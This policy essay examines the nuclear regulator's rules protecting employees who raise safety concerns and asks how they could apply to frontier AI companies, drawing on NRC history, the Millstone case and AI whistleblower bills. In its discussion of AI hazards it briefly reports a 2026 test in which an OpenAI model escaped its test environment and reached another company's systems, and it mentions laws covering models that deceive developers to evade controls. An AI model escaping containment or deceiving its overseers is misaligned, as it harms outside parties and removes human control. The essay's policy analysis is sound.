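# Adapting the Nuclear Industry's Safety-Conscious Work Environment Rules to Frontier AI Developers

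## The nuclear speak-up policy and the AI companies it might be applied to

A safety-conscious work environment is a workplace where employees can raise safety concerns with their managers and the government without fear of retaliation. The term comes from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear power plants and other users of nuclear material. Since 1996 the Commission has expected every company it licenses to maintain such a workplace, and it can punish a company that retaliates against an employee for speaking up.

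No equivalent agency oversees the companies that build the most advanced AI models. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about the risks of their own work. California has since passed a law that protects some employees who report such risks, and members of Congress have proposed others. These measures mostly help employees who have already decided to speak. The NRC's policy also covers whether employees think it is safe to speak and whether the company acts on their concerns. How far the policy could be adapted to AI companies depends on how much of it relies on conditions specific to nuclear power.

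### The licence and the policy

Congress created the NRC in 1974, and most of the agency's powers come from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. A company may not run a power reactor without an NRC licence, and many hospitals, laboratories and industrial firms need one to handle radioactive material. The licence specifies the holder and the activities allowed, and the holder must follow the licence's conditions and the Commission's rules for as long as it operates. An applicant for a reactor licence must first submit its design and safety analysis for review. The Commission can later amend, suspend or revoke the licence.

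The founding text on speaking up is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry To Raise Safety Concerns* (1996), a five-page policy statement published in the Federal Register on 14 May 1996. It applies to licensees, licence applicants, and their contractors and subcontractors. It defines a safety-conscious work environment as one where employees feel free to take concerns to management and the NRC without fear, and where the company promptly reviews each concern, ranks it by its potential importance for safety, resolves it, and tells employees the outcome. A company that never punished anyone for raising concerns would still fall short if it left those concerns unaddressed. The NRC's current web page, *Safety Conscious Work Environment*, devotes most of its definition to how companies handle the concerns they receive.

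In the policy, "concern" covers potential and actual problems with operations, radiological releases, safeguards, radiation protection and other matters that the NRC regulates. The Commission accepted that some concerns would turn out to be trivial or mistaken, and it wanted to hear them anyway.

A policy statement is weaker than a regulation, and the Commission wrote that its expectations and suggestions "do not establish new requirements". The ban on retaliation, however, is binding law under the Commission's regulations and section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, and the NRC can take enforcement action against those who break it.

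### What the Commission asked for

The longest part of the statement covers how a company finds and fixes its problems. The Commission wanted staff to be comfortable going straight to a supervisor, and it wanted another route for those who are not. It reasoned that even in a good workplace some people will avoid the normal chain of command, and that their concerns may be just as legitimate. It listed four alternatives that licensees had already tried: an open door to a higher-level manager, a route to the quality assurance group, an ombudsman, and an employee concerns program, which is a company office outside the normal chain of command that takes and investigates reports. None of these is compulsory, and each licensee decides what it needs based on its size, the complexity of its operations, its hazards and its history of allegations. The Commission judged that the success of such a program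 depended above all on visible support from management and on what employees thought of it.

The Commission hoped that training would reduce two problems. Supervisors under pressure to cut operating and maintenance costs may seem unreceptive to a concern that would cost money or delay the schedule, and first-line supervisors may come to see a person who goes over their heads as a "problem employee". The Commission also suggested that companies reward ideas for their contribution to safety as well as for the money they save, and use self-assessments to check whether employees feel free to speak up. None of this advice is specific to reactors, and a supervisor at an AI company with a release date to meet is in much the same position.

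The policy covers contractors separately because their employees had brought a number of retaliation complaints. The Commission holds the licensee responsible for the working environment its contractors maintain, and the ban on retaliation also binds the contractors directly. The NRC therefore considers action against both companies if a contractor punishes an employee for raising a concern. To decide how much the licensee is to blame, the agency looks at how closely the contractor's work relates to the licensed activity, whether the licensee reviewed and audited the contractor's practices, whether it could have prevented the retaliation, and what it did once it learned of the complaint. The Commission suggested that licensees address these matters in their contracts.

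When an employee alleges retaliation, the Commission expects senior managers to know about the allegation and to make sure that someone at the right level reviews the facts and, if necessary, remedies the harm. It prefers that companies settle such disputes early and without the government, and it considers their efforts when deciding on a sanction. One option, voluntary for both sides, is a "holding period", in which the company maintains or restores the employee's pay and benefits while the dispute is open.

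Employees who raise concerns can still be disciplined, and a company may conclude after a full review that it was right to dismiss one. In that case, the Commission suggests that management explain to other employees, as far as privacy allows, why the dismissal was not retaliation, and repeat that it wants to hear concerns. This advice addresses the chilling effect, in which employees become reluctant to speak up after seeing someone punished for it. According to the Commission, the perception of retaliation alone can have this effect, so a company that successfully defends a dismissal may still have employees who are reluctant to report safety problems.

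The last part sets out the responsibilities of employers and employees. Some nuclear workers are employed to find faults, in quality assurance, radiation protection or security. The Commission encourages everyone else to raise safety issues too, but its binding rules require this only for the reporting of certain defects and for radiological working conditions. It normally expects employees to tell the licensee before they tell the NRC, or at the same time, because the licensee bears the primary responsibility for safety and usually has the detailed knowledge of the plant and the resources to deal with a problem quickly. The Commission describes the NRC as "a safety valve and not ... a substitute forum".

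Expecting employees to raise concerns with their company first could easily lead managers to punish those who go to the government first. To guard against this, the NRC lets employees come to it at any time and promises close scrutiny of any case in which an employer punishes someone for bypassing the company. This arrangement depends on a regulator that understands the technology well enough to act when the company does not, and employees of AI companies have nobody quite like that to turn to.

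### Where the policy came from

The policy grew out of questions about how well the NRC protected people who reported safety problems. In 1993, the Commission set up a team to reassess its program for protecting them. Several of the many recommendations in the team's January 1994 report, NUREG-1499, concerned a policy statement on the working environment. The Commission published a draft of the statement for comment in February 1995.

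The comments on the draft conflicted. One objection was that it would discourage employees from coming to the NRC, since it expected them to go to their employer first. Another was that its passages on employee concerns programs and contractors were too prescriptive, and that the Commission was imposing new requirements without following rulemaking procedures. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, met NRC staff in two public meetings and submitted its own rewrite of the draft. A more basic objection was that the policy would be unnecessary if the NRC simply used its existing powers against those who retaliate.

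The Commission made concessions to each side in the final text. It deleted a sentence under which employees who reported to the NRC would, in most situations, still have had a duty to inform their employer. It clarified that alternative channels were optional, and that senior managers had to make sure someone investigated a complaint but did not have to resolve it themselves. It also changed "quality-conscious" to "safety-conscious" throughout.

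The Commission rejected the argument that enforcement alone would be enough. That argument will come up again for AI, where a legislator could ban retaliation and leave the rest to the companies. The best reply in the statement is the chilling effect, because a sanction reaches one employer after one proven case and does little for colleagues who have already concluded that speaking up is risky. But the Commission conceded that the measures it recommended would not necessarily protect an employee from retaliation or remove all personal cost of seeking a remedy.

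The NRC has kept the policy and expanded on it. It issued more detailed guidance in 2005, and in 2011 it published a wider policy statement that includes an environment for raising concerns among the traits of a good safety culture.

### Frontier developers and the laws for their employees

A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI, is a company that trains the most capable AI models. State laws define the term more exactly, by the computing power used in training. According to a comparison last updated in July 2026 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, California's threshold is 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion) to train a single model. Most of the duties apply to "large" developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York and Illinois use the same thresholds. The European Union's threshold is ten times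 lower, at 10^25 operations.

California's law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. State senator Scott Wiener wrote it, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, though some Illinois duties start a year later.

No federal law deals specifically with whistleblowers at AI companies. The leading proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, leads the House version. Thirteen months after the Senate introduction, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker*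 (2026) still listed both versions at the first stage of the legislative process, "introduced".

In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress treats as one it must pass. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) called this the proposal's best chance of a vote, which had not taken place when the paper was written on 20 August. A month earlier, the same three people and a fourth colleague had published a longer analysis, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026). It found that the whistleblower bill already met most of what strong legislation requires, and suggested five categories of amendment.

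The Great American AI Act is a much larger text that includes its own whistleblower protections. Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released it as a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026 to gather comments before a formal introduction, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). Within days it drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups, as the Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. On 23 July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Baeza Garcia (2026) described in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* as drawn from the larger draft. It covers transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to the sponsors' summary in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national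 rules for advanced AI* (2026).

House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026) describes three competing proposals from early December: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so SB 53 would remain in force under any of them. But the present Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced.

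Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to improve the federal bills by copying a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that penalises companies merely for imposing a silencing agreement. They draw no example from the nuclear industry. The EU's Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI, which METR includes in its comparison, is closer to the NRC's idea because it addresses the workplace itself. Its signatories, including the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, commit themselves to a healthy internal risk culture. The Code gives as examples open challenge to decisions about risk, channels for reporting concerns, and no retaliation against employees who report to the authorities.

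### What is different about AI

No American statute requires a frontier developer to hold a licence before it trains or releases a model. Nuclear companies take the NRC's expectations seriously partly because the NRC also decides whether they may operate. An AI regulator would need another source of leverage over developers.

This difference is shrinking. A June 2026 executive order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to Cameron (2026) in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August without publishing it, and by October Conner (2026) was calling the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. The vice president, however, praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them when the administration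 announced a further order and an accord with the industry on 29 September, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. Schiff's MONITOR Act would make approval before release a legal requirement, but the approval would attach to a model, whereas an NRC licence binds the company that runs the plant for as long as it runs it. Control over when a model is released does not obviously give the government control over how the company treats its staff.

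Trade secrecy is the second obstacle. The NRC has a reactor's design and safety analysis on file, so an employee who reports a fault often describes something the agency already knows in outline. At an AI company, the evidence for a concern may be information the company hides from its rivals, such as training methods or test results for an unreleased model. State legislators have begun to address this. *SB 53* exempts protected employees' reports from California's public records law, and Illinois will let developers hold outside auditors to confidentiality agreements and limits on copying.

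AI's hazards are also less well defined. A nuclear worker can often point to a written requirement that the plant has failed to meet. AI law has few such requirements, and legislators have not settled on what counts as a catastrophe. SB 53 covers death or injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, through listed routes such as biological weapons or a model that escapes its developer's control. The European list adds harmful manipulation. The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, notes that the Great American AI Act draft drops the states' condition that the harm come from a single incident. The draft's definition of a "critical safety incident" also omits a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, which the state laws include.

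Sayidali and colleagues illustrate this with a 2026 cybersecurity test in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They write that it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had seen the danger beforehand and reported it to the government.

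## How the NRC enforces a policy that is not itself a rule

Nine years after the policy statement, the NRC had still not made it a requirement. The agency's *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005) states that companies are "expected, although not required by regulation," to maintain such an environment. It offers sixteen pages of suggestions on training, employee concerns programs, surveys, contractors and the prevention of retaliation. Companies could decline all of them and did not have to reply to the NRC. The NRC added that its inspectors would continue to judge plants as they already did, without using the guidance.

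L. Joseph Callan, then the agency's most senior staff official, had explained the legal position to the commissioners eight years earlier in *Resolution of Public Comments in Response to Request for Public Comments* (Callan, 1997). He said they could not take enforcement action over a poor environment itself, only over its results. If employees are too afraid to report faults, a reactor operator may break the quality assurance rule that obliges it to identify them. If a manager punishes someone for reporting, the company breaks the ban on retaliation. If employees are frightened but neither of these things has happened yet, the company is not breaking a rule. The NRC can still put pressure on it, by means that depend heavily on the licence.

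### The binding rules

Section 50.7 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.7) bans retaliation at power reactors. As printed in *Employee protection* (2011), it forbids licensees, licence applicants, and their contractors and subcontractors from discriminating against an employee for engaging in protected activity. Discrimination means dismissal or any other action that affects pay or the terms, conditions or privileges of the job.

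Protected activity includes telling the employer or the NRC about a possible violation, and asking the NRC to take action against the employer. It also includes testifying before the Commission, before Congress or in other federal and state proceedings. Refusing to take part in an illegal practice is protected only if the employee points out the illegality to the employer. The rule also protects people who help with any of these activities or are about to, even if no formal proceeding begins.

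The protection does not cover an employee who deliberately causes a violation without direction from the employer, and an employee who reports a concern can still be disciplined for other reasons. Each licensee must post an NRC notice of these rights where employees can see it on their way to or from work. A separate clause bans agreements that restrict protected activity.

Similar rules elsewhere in the code cover companies that handle radioactive material, store spent fuel or dispose of waste. In July 2026, the eCFR, the government's online edition of the code, still listed section 50.7 under *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*. The new Part 53, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, has its own employee protection section. The wording of these rules may change. According to *Actions to Address Executive Order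 14300*, an analysis by the environmental group Clean Air Task Force, the president ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's rules, with final versions due by November 2026.

These rules apply mainly to companies. To act against an individual manager, the NRC uses section 50.5, which requires it to show that the manager's misconduct was deliberate.

Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act covers much the same conduct as section 50.7, but it is a statute, and the Department of Labor hears complaints under it. Its text in the U.S. Code, *Employee protection*, opens with a ban on dismissing or otherwise discriminating against an employee. Congress strengthened the section in 1992 by lengthening the deadline for complaints from 30 days to 180 and by extending or clarifying protection for several groups, including employees who take a concern directly to their employer. The NRC explained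 these changes when it updated its rules to match.

### One complaint, two agencies

Suppose a technician at a reactor tells a supervisor that someone has falsified an inspection record, and a month later the company fires the technician. The technician can go to the Labor Department, the NRC, or both. The Labor Department can order a remedy for the technician. The NRC cannot, but it can sanction the company.

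The complaint to the Labor Department has to arrive within 180 days of the dismissal. The department investigates and makes an initial finding, and the case can then go to a hearing before an administrative law judge, who works within the executive branch. If the technician wins, the department can order the company to reinstate the technician and pay lost wages and compensatory damages.

All this can take years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission noted in 1997 that under section 211 an employee could get even temporary reinstatement only after a judge had found in the employee's favour. Its staff drafted legislation to allow temporary reinstatement after the department's first investigation. *Policy Statement, "Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry"* (Taylor, 1996), which recommended the 1996 policy statement, described a long dispute between Florida Power & Light and a worker named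 Saporito, who had taken safety concerns to the NRC and refused to reveal them to managers. The case numbers date from 1989, and in March 1996 a judge had yet to decide whether the company would have dismissed Saporito anyway for other reasons. Since 2005, Congress has allowed an employee who has waited a year without a final decision to take the case to a federal court.

The NRC treats the technician's report as an allegation. Under its internal directive, *Management of Allegations* (2024), staff assess how much the alleged fault matters for safety and respond at once if it is urgent. They normally protect the identity of the person who made the report, except in retaliation cases, because the NRC can hardly ask a company why it dismissed someone without naming that person.

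The technician must next make a prima facie showing, meaning enough facts to suggest retaliation if the company offers no answer. The NRC then offers mediation as an alternative to an investigation. The parties can use the NRC's mediation program or the company's own, and NRC lawyers check any settlement for terms that the agency's rules forbid. Mediation does not extend the deadline for filing a complaint with the Labor Department, so a technician who negotiates for seven months and then gives up has lost the right to complain there.

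Without mediation, the case can go to the NRC's Office of Investigations, even if the Labor Department is already looking into it. The NRC does not investigate every case that Labor has. According to Callan, the Commission told staff in September 1997 to consider in such cases whether the company had a recent history of retaliation findings, whether the conduct was especially bad, and whether other signs suggested that the working environment was getting worse. When the investigators substantiate an allegation, they inform the Department of Justice, which can prosecute. The NRC's Office of Enforcement handles civil sanctions.

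### Sanctions on companies, contractors and managers

Under section 50.7, the NRC can respond to retaliation by denying, suspending or revoking a licence, imposing a civil penalty, or taking other enforcement action. The civil penalties are modest. The NRC (2008) put the legal maximum at $140,000 per violation per day, the original $100,000 adjusted for inflation. The team whose 1994 report led to the policy statement had wanted a maximum of $500,000 for retaliation. The Commission put off the decision, and a second internal review concluded that no increase was necessary.

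One case against the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, shows how much work it can take to impose a small penalty. The NRC's *James Luehman; Denial of Petition for Rulemaking* (2011) recounts that NRC staff ordered the company to pay $110,000 for passing over an employee for a job, partly because of protected activity. The company said it had made the choice for business reasons alone. After 25 days of hearings, a licensing board (an NRC panel that judges such disputes) found a violation but cut the penalty to $44,000, because the protected activity might have played only a small part. The company appealed. In 2004 the Commission ruled on what each side has to prove and sent the case back, and the two sides settled that November. Neither sum would have mattered much to a company with three nuclear plants. The investigation and the publicity were probably a greater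 deterrent than the penalty.

The NRC's rules also banned retaliation by contractors, but for years they provided for civil penalties only against licensees and applicants. *Rulemaking Plan* (Reyes, 2004) asked the Commission for approval to close this gap, and in November 2007 the NRC amended the rules so that it could impose civil penalties on contractors too.

The NRC has been reluctant to punish individual managers. The National Nuclear Safety Network, which commented on the draft policy statement, wanted automatic sanctions for managers who retaliate, like those for nuclear workers who fail a drug test. Taylor replied that a drug test gives a result, whereas evidence of retaliation is almost always circumstantial and investigators need time to collect and weigh it. He wrote that the NRC normally considers action against the supervisors responsible, but that a violation by the company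 does not always justify such action and NRC policy calls for restraint.

The NRC does sometimes take enforcement action. In one case, it barred a senior manager from licensed work for five years for involvement in intimidating an employee who had raised a safety concern. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that monitors nuclear safety, complained that few managers would learn of the case because the NRC had announced the order only in a press release, and companies train their staff on the agency's Information Notices. Callan promised to make better use of the notices.

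### Letters and orders about the whole workplace

Each of these sanctions requires the NRC to prove that someone punished a particular employee. For a workplace where people are simply afraid, the NRC's main tool is the chilling effect letter. In it, the agency tells a company that it believes employees may be reluctant to raise concerns and asks what the company is doing about it. The NRC's *Allegation Manual* (2016) contains the instructions for these letters. The agency can send one without having found a violation, as it did in 2001 to the University of Missouri-Columbia, which runs a research reactor.

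The Office of Investigations had opened the case in May 2000 to find out whether managers had discriminated against a senior research scientist for raising safety concerns. An anonymous source alleged that managers had also created a chilling effect. The investigators finished by 24 October. They did not substantiate the alleged discrimination and identified no violation of NRC requirements. But they did substantiate the anonymous allegation, finding that staff were reluctant to raise safety concerns with management because they feared retaliation.

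The NRC had also cited the reactor in September 1994 for retaliation against two employees. The university's own investigations then found that fear of retaliation was discouraging others, and the university took steps to correct this. Six years later, the NRC doubted that the effect of those steps had lasted.

On 5 March 2001, the NRC (2001) wrote to the university's chancellor, Richard Wallace, and gave the university 60 days to submit two written assessments under oath or affirmation. The first had to cover how free the reactor's employees were to report problems without fear. The NRC suggested basing it on a review by someone whose normal work did not involve the reactor. The second had to cover whether the earlier corrective steps were still working and, if that was in doubt, include a plan. The NRC placed the letter on the public record, said it would do the same with the reply, and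 asked the university to present its results at a public meeting.

The NRC wrote in the letter that licensees "must" promote a safety-conscious work environment, which is stronger than anything in its policy. But only the demand for information was binding on the university. The NRC cited provisions of the Atomic Energy Act on gathering information from licensees and revoking licences, and explained that it needed the answers to decide what action to take, if any. A regulation, 10 CFR 50.9, requires everything a licensee tells the Commission to be complete and accurate in all material respects. So although the university had no legal duty to make its employees feel safe, once the NRC asked, it was legally required to find out whether they did and to report truthfully.

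This is a clever use of limited powers, but it is slow and fairly gentle. More than four months passed between the end of the investigation and the letter. The letter carried no penalty and, in effect, ordered the university only to look into the matter. It also depended on someone contacting the NRC, which is least likely where employees are most afraid.

When a letter is not enough, the NRC can issue an order that modifies, suspends or revokes a licence or requires specific actions. According to the agency's enforcement manual, orders can apply to any area of licensed activity. A confirmatory order binds a company to steps it has already agreed to take, often in mediation with the NRC after an investigation. Such an order can require one company to carry out a survey or training program that the 2005 guidance only suggests. The NRC can also impose an order without the company's agreement,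 and in October 1996 it required the Millstone plant in Connecticut to bring in an independent group to oversee its handling of employees' concerns.

### The attempt to write a rule

Four months after the Millstone order, the Commission asked the public whether it should make the policy firmer. The policy statement was less than a year old, but an independent review of Millstone, along with allegation data from across the industry, suggested that some licensees were not meeting it.

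The request for comment of 26 February 1997 included a draft rule under which licensees "shall establish and maintain" a safety-conscious work environment. The draft listed the attributes of such an environment, including a strong and independent quality assurance organisation and a clear policy that safety overrides production and schedules. The NRC would watch for warning signs, none of which would be conclusive alone. If its executive director decided that a licensee had failed to meet the requirement, the NRC could order the licensee to set up an employee concerns program, commission an independent survey, accept an independent oversight group or adopt a holding period. It could also impose civil penalties.

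The holding period, until then voluntary, was the most contentious item. A company under such an order would have to keep paying an employee who complained of retaliation until it had investigated and given a final answer, and for two weeks after that. If the employee went to the Labor Department within those two weeks, the pay would continue until the department's initial finding. The company could put the employee in another job or on paid leave. The Commission thought an employee who lost the case should keep the pay. It accepted that this might look unfair to the company, but gave more weight to the chilling effect on everyone else at the plant.

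The Commission gave several reasons for preferring a rule. A rule would tie the working environment to the company's fitness to run a plant and place burdens only on companies whose own efforts had failed. It might also reduce litigation, since a company would find it harder to call an order arbitrary if the NRC had already published what it would do and when. The Commission also suggested a weaker version, which would put the same scheme in its enforcement policy or a new policy statement, and a stronger one, which would require every licensee to adopt a holding period and survey its employees.

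Almost all of the 31 comments opposed the plan. The Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association, called it an "unjustified radical departure from existing policy". It argued that the NRC's judgments would be subjective, and that a mistaken one could do harm by persuading workers that their managers treated concerns unfairly. It also argued that the NRC had no power to require a holding period, and expected such a requirement to encourage baseless complaints and discourage early settlements.

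More surprisingly, the Union of Concerned Scientists also opposed the proposal. It thought the 1996 policy statement would be enough if the NRC enforced its existing rules rigorously and consistently. A local branch of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers supported the proposal because it thought the existing rules were inadequate. The firm Cheney & Associates doubted that the proposal differed much from earlier efforts, which it thought had failed because neither the government nor the companies respected them. It wanted criminal penalties for people who identified safety problems but didn't report them.

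Callan recommended dropping the plan in November 1997, and all the commissioners agreed. The NRC's *Safety-Conscious Work Environment; Withdrawal of Proposal* (1998) gave two main reasons: the agency needed flexibility to treat each case separately, and it already had enough requirements and policies. The NRC rejected a compulsory holding period because of the legal doubts and because employees might abuse it. The Commission still decided to keep looking for early signs of trouble. The NRC recorded that Commissioner Diaz voted against that part on the grounds that the staff had more urgent licensing work.

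The claim that existing powers were sufficient is at least half right. The NRC had imposed independent oversight at Millstone without such a rule, and four years later it could still question the University of Missouri under oath. But it gave up a duty that applies before anything has gone wrong, along with published criteria for when the agency will step in. The institute's complaint about subjectivity is fair, but the case-by-case approach does not resolve it, because an official still has to judge whether people are afraid, now with less public guidance on what should follow.

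### The refusal to require training

The Union of Concerned Scientists made a narrower request in August 1999, when its nuclear safety engineer, David Lochbaum, petitioned the NRC to make licensees train everyone from first-line supervisors to company officers in the employee protection rules. With that training, managers accused of retaliation could no longer plead ignorance of the law, and the NRC could hold them personally accountable under the deliberate misconduct rule. The request fits the group's 1997 position because it aimed to make existing rules easier to enforce against individuals.

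The NRC received 153 comment letters. With Lochbaum's agreement, it referred the question to a task group already reviewing how the agency handled retaliation cases. The NRC denied the petition in a letter to Lochbaum on 29 April 2004 (NRC, 2004). The task group had concluded that training would not solve the problem, because a record that a manager attended a course does not prove that the manager later retaliated deliberately. The agency also considered its rules already clear and adequate, and preferred to let companies design their own programs.

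The point about proof is correct, but it doesn't refute the petition's argument. Lochbaum wanted to remove an excuse, and a training record does that even if investigators still have to show intent by other means. The preference for flexibility is the more serious objection, though a company required to train its managers would still have plenty of room to decide how.

The NRC offered guidance instead. The resulting 2005 document suggests topics for the training that the agency had declined to require. Industry representatives objected even to the draft guidance, arguing that the industry should write any such guidance itself, according to an October notice from the NRC (2004).

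A similar debate arose at the Department of Energy (DOE), which oversees the former plutonium production site at Hanford in Washington state, when the group Hanford Challenge petitioned it to make a safety-conscious work environment a regulatory requirement. DOE (2010) reported that the vast majority of comments recommended refusal, on the grounds that a new rule would duplicate existing employee protections. Supporters feared that the department's sites would be unsafe unless people could speak up.

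### What rests on the licence

The employee's remedy does not depend on a licence. Section 211 gives the employee a right, a deadline, an agency to complain to and a remedy, and Congress could write the same for any industry. Section 211 still relies on the licensing system in one respect, because much of the conduct it protects concerns violations of nuclear law and NRC requirements.

The NRC's own ban on retaliation covers nearly the same acts but has a different legal basis. The agency derives this power from the Atomic Energy Act, including the sections on commercial licences and their revocation. An NRC appeal board upheld that reading in 1979 in a case about the Callaway plant in Missouri. Most of the tools aimed at the workplace as a whole also come from the Act.

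| Power | Present basis | Without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Reinstatement, back pay and damages | Section 211, through the Labor Department | Works as it stands |
| Civil penalties for retaliation | Atomic Energy Act and NRC rules | Possible if a statute sets the ban and the penalty |
| Sworn answers about the workplace | NRC's power to question licensees | Possible if a statute gives an agency that power |
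| Orders for surveys or independent oversight | NRC's authority over licensed activity | Possible, but a statute would have to define the trigger and the limits |
| Barring a manager from the industry | NRC's control over who does licensed work | Difficult, unless a statute defines the work some other way |
| Suspending or revoking permission to operate | The licence | Not available |

If another regulator published the NRC's policy statement word for word, the statement would only be advice unless the regulator could at least demand answers and issue orders.

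## How well the nuclear regime has worked

The nuclear regime is supposed to make plants safer by getting employees to speak up. After thirty years, the evidence on either point is thin. It consists mainly of one recovery that the NRC documented closely, one serious failure, and a group of federal audits from the 1990s.

### Millstone

The best evidence comes from Millstone, a three-reactor site in Waterford, Connecticut, where the NRC used almost every power it had. Northeast Nuclear Energy Company, part of Northeast Utilities, ran the site. From the late 1980s, employees regularly sent the NRC safety concerns and complaints of retaliation. *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (Callan, 1998) reports that the agency substantiated many of them and took enforcement action, but that the company kept mishandling employees' concerns.

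The company's managers had repeated warnings. An internal task group reported in August 1991 that employees and managers lacked mutual trust and respect. A contractor found in May 1995 that some of the old culture remained. In January 1996, another company review concluded that managers tended to punish employees who raised safety concerns rather than reward them.

By then the reactors were shutting down for other reasons. Unit 1 stopped for refuelling in November 1995, and the NRC found possible violations in its refuelling practices and the cooling of its spent fuel. The company shut down Units 2 and 3 in February and March 1996 because of problems with safety equipment. In June the NRC moved all three to a category of its watch list that plants could leave only with the Commission's permission.

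The NRC's *Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (1996), issued on 24 October, set two conditions for restarting any unit. The company had 60 days to write and begin a plan for handling employees' concerns and preventing retaliation. It had 30 days to propose an outside organisation, subject to NRC approval, to oversee the plan. The overseer's staff must not have worked on the activities they would oversee. The overseer had free access to the site, could investigate alleged retaliation, and had to report to the company and the NRC at the same time, at least quarterly. If employees brought the overseer a safety concern that they would not take to the company or the NRC, it had to pass the concern to the NRC. Oversight would continue until the NRC was satisfied.

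Northeast Utilities proposed Little Harbor Consultants, and the NRC provisionally approved the firm in April 1997. The firm's contract barred it from working for Northeast Utilities for a year after the order ended, so that it could not expect to win new business with a flattering report.

Little Harbor assessed the site against 12 attributes of a strong safety culture. It interviewed 239 workers in June and July 1997 and 298 in February 1998, choosing them from every work group and department. The questions covered whether people would raise concerns and whether they trusted the company to deal with them. The consultants also read case files, attended meetings and investigated complaints of retaliation. They graded each attribute on a five-step colour scale from red (significant weakness) to green (world class), and any grade below the middle one, yellow, was unacceptable for restart. They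 applied the same scale to four criteria that the company had set itself:

- employees are willing to raise concerns;
- managers evaluate and resolve them;
- the employee concerns program deals with those that managers do not resolve;
- managers find and fix the parts of the site where the environment is poor.

The first months went badly. In July 1997, Little Harbor reported that the concerns program was not following its own manual and that some employees had lost confidence in it. That summer, managers took action against two contractors who worked on motor-operated valves, then reversed it as inappropriate. The company responded by creating a board of senior managers to review serious disciplinary measures before they were taken. It also increased the program's staff from three or four people to about 25 and set up a separate group of about 15 to look after the working environment. By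 April 1998, Little Harbor had made 111 recommendations and was fully satisfied with the company's response to 43 of them.

That month Callan advised the Commission that the working environment was good enough for Unit 3 to restart. NRC staff had relied heavily on Little Harbor but had also sent their own team, read 18 case files and observed training. A panel of Millstone employees also had to give its approval. The Commission authorised the restart on 15 June 1998. It ended the oversight in March 1999, after *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (Travers, 1999) reported that the company had kept up its performance with little help from the consultants. Travers still saw "some fragility" in the programs and recommended further inspections.

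### How far to trust the Millstone results

Some of the figures from Millstone are less informative than they look. In August 1997, Little Harbor told the NRC that 100 percent of the employees it had interviewed were willing to raise safety concerns. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists wrote to the NRC the same day, objecting that the presentation implied employees felt free to raise concerns with the company. The figure is hard to reconcile with Little Harbor's other findings that summer, and because it was already at the maximum, it could not rise if conditions improved.

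The NRC was also inconsistent about what the number of allegations meant. In the 1996 order, it treated an average of 42 a year as a sign that the company's own programs were failing. In 1997 it received 74, more than for any other nuclear site in the country, and Callan argued that this did not by itself indicate a poor environment, because managers were urging people to report. When the number fell in late 1998, Travers counted that as progress. Each reading is plausible, but by switching between them the NRC could have used almost any number to support a restart.

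In 1996, employees took 96 concerns to the company and 71 allegations to the NRC. In 1997, the company received 199 concerns and the NRC received 74 allegations. The company substantiated about 55 percent of its concerns in both years, so the additional reports were no weaker than the earlier ones. The faster growth in reports to the company is probably the best sign that employees had begun to trust its program, although the concerns also covered matters such as sexual harassment and poor management.

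The improvement was still holding eleven months after the oversight ended. The Nuclear Energy Advisory Council's *Verbatim Proceedings* (2000), a transcript of a Connecticut state panel's meeting, records what Little Harbor found on later visits. The concerns program asked its users why they had not gone to their managers. According to the program's own records, 5.7 percent cited fear of retaliation in 1998, about 2 percent in 1999, and nobody in the latest quarter. The most common reason was now doubt that managers would solve the problem. The consultants also noticed that recent incidents tended to involve new supervisors who had missed the training or not absorbed it. By this time the company was employing Little Harbor by choice, after NRC staff raised no objection to lifting the one-year ban.

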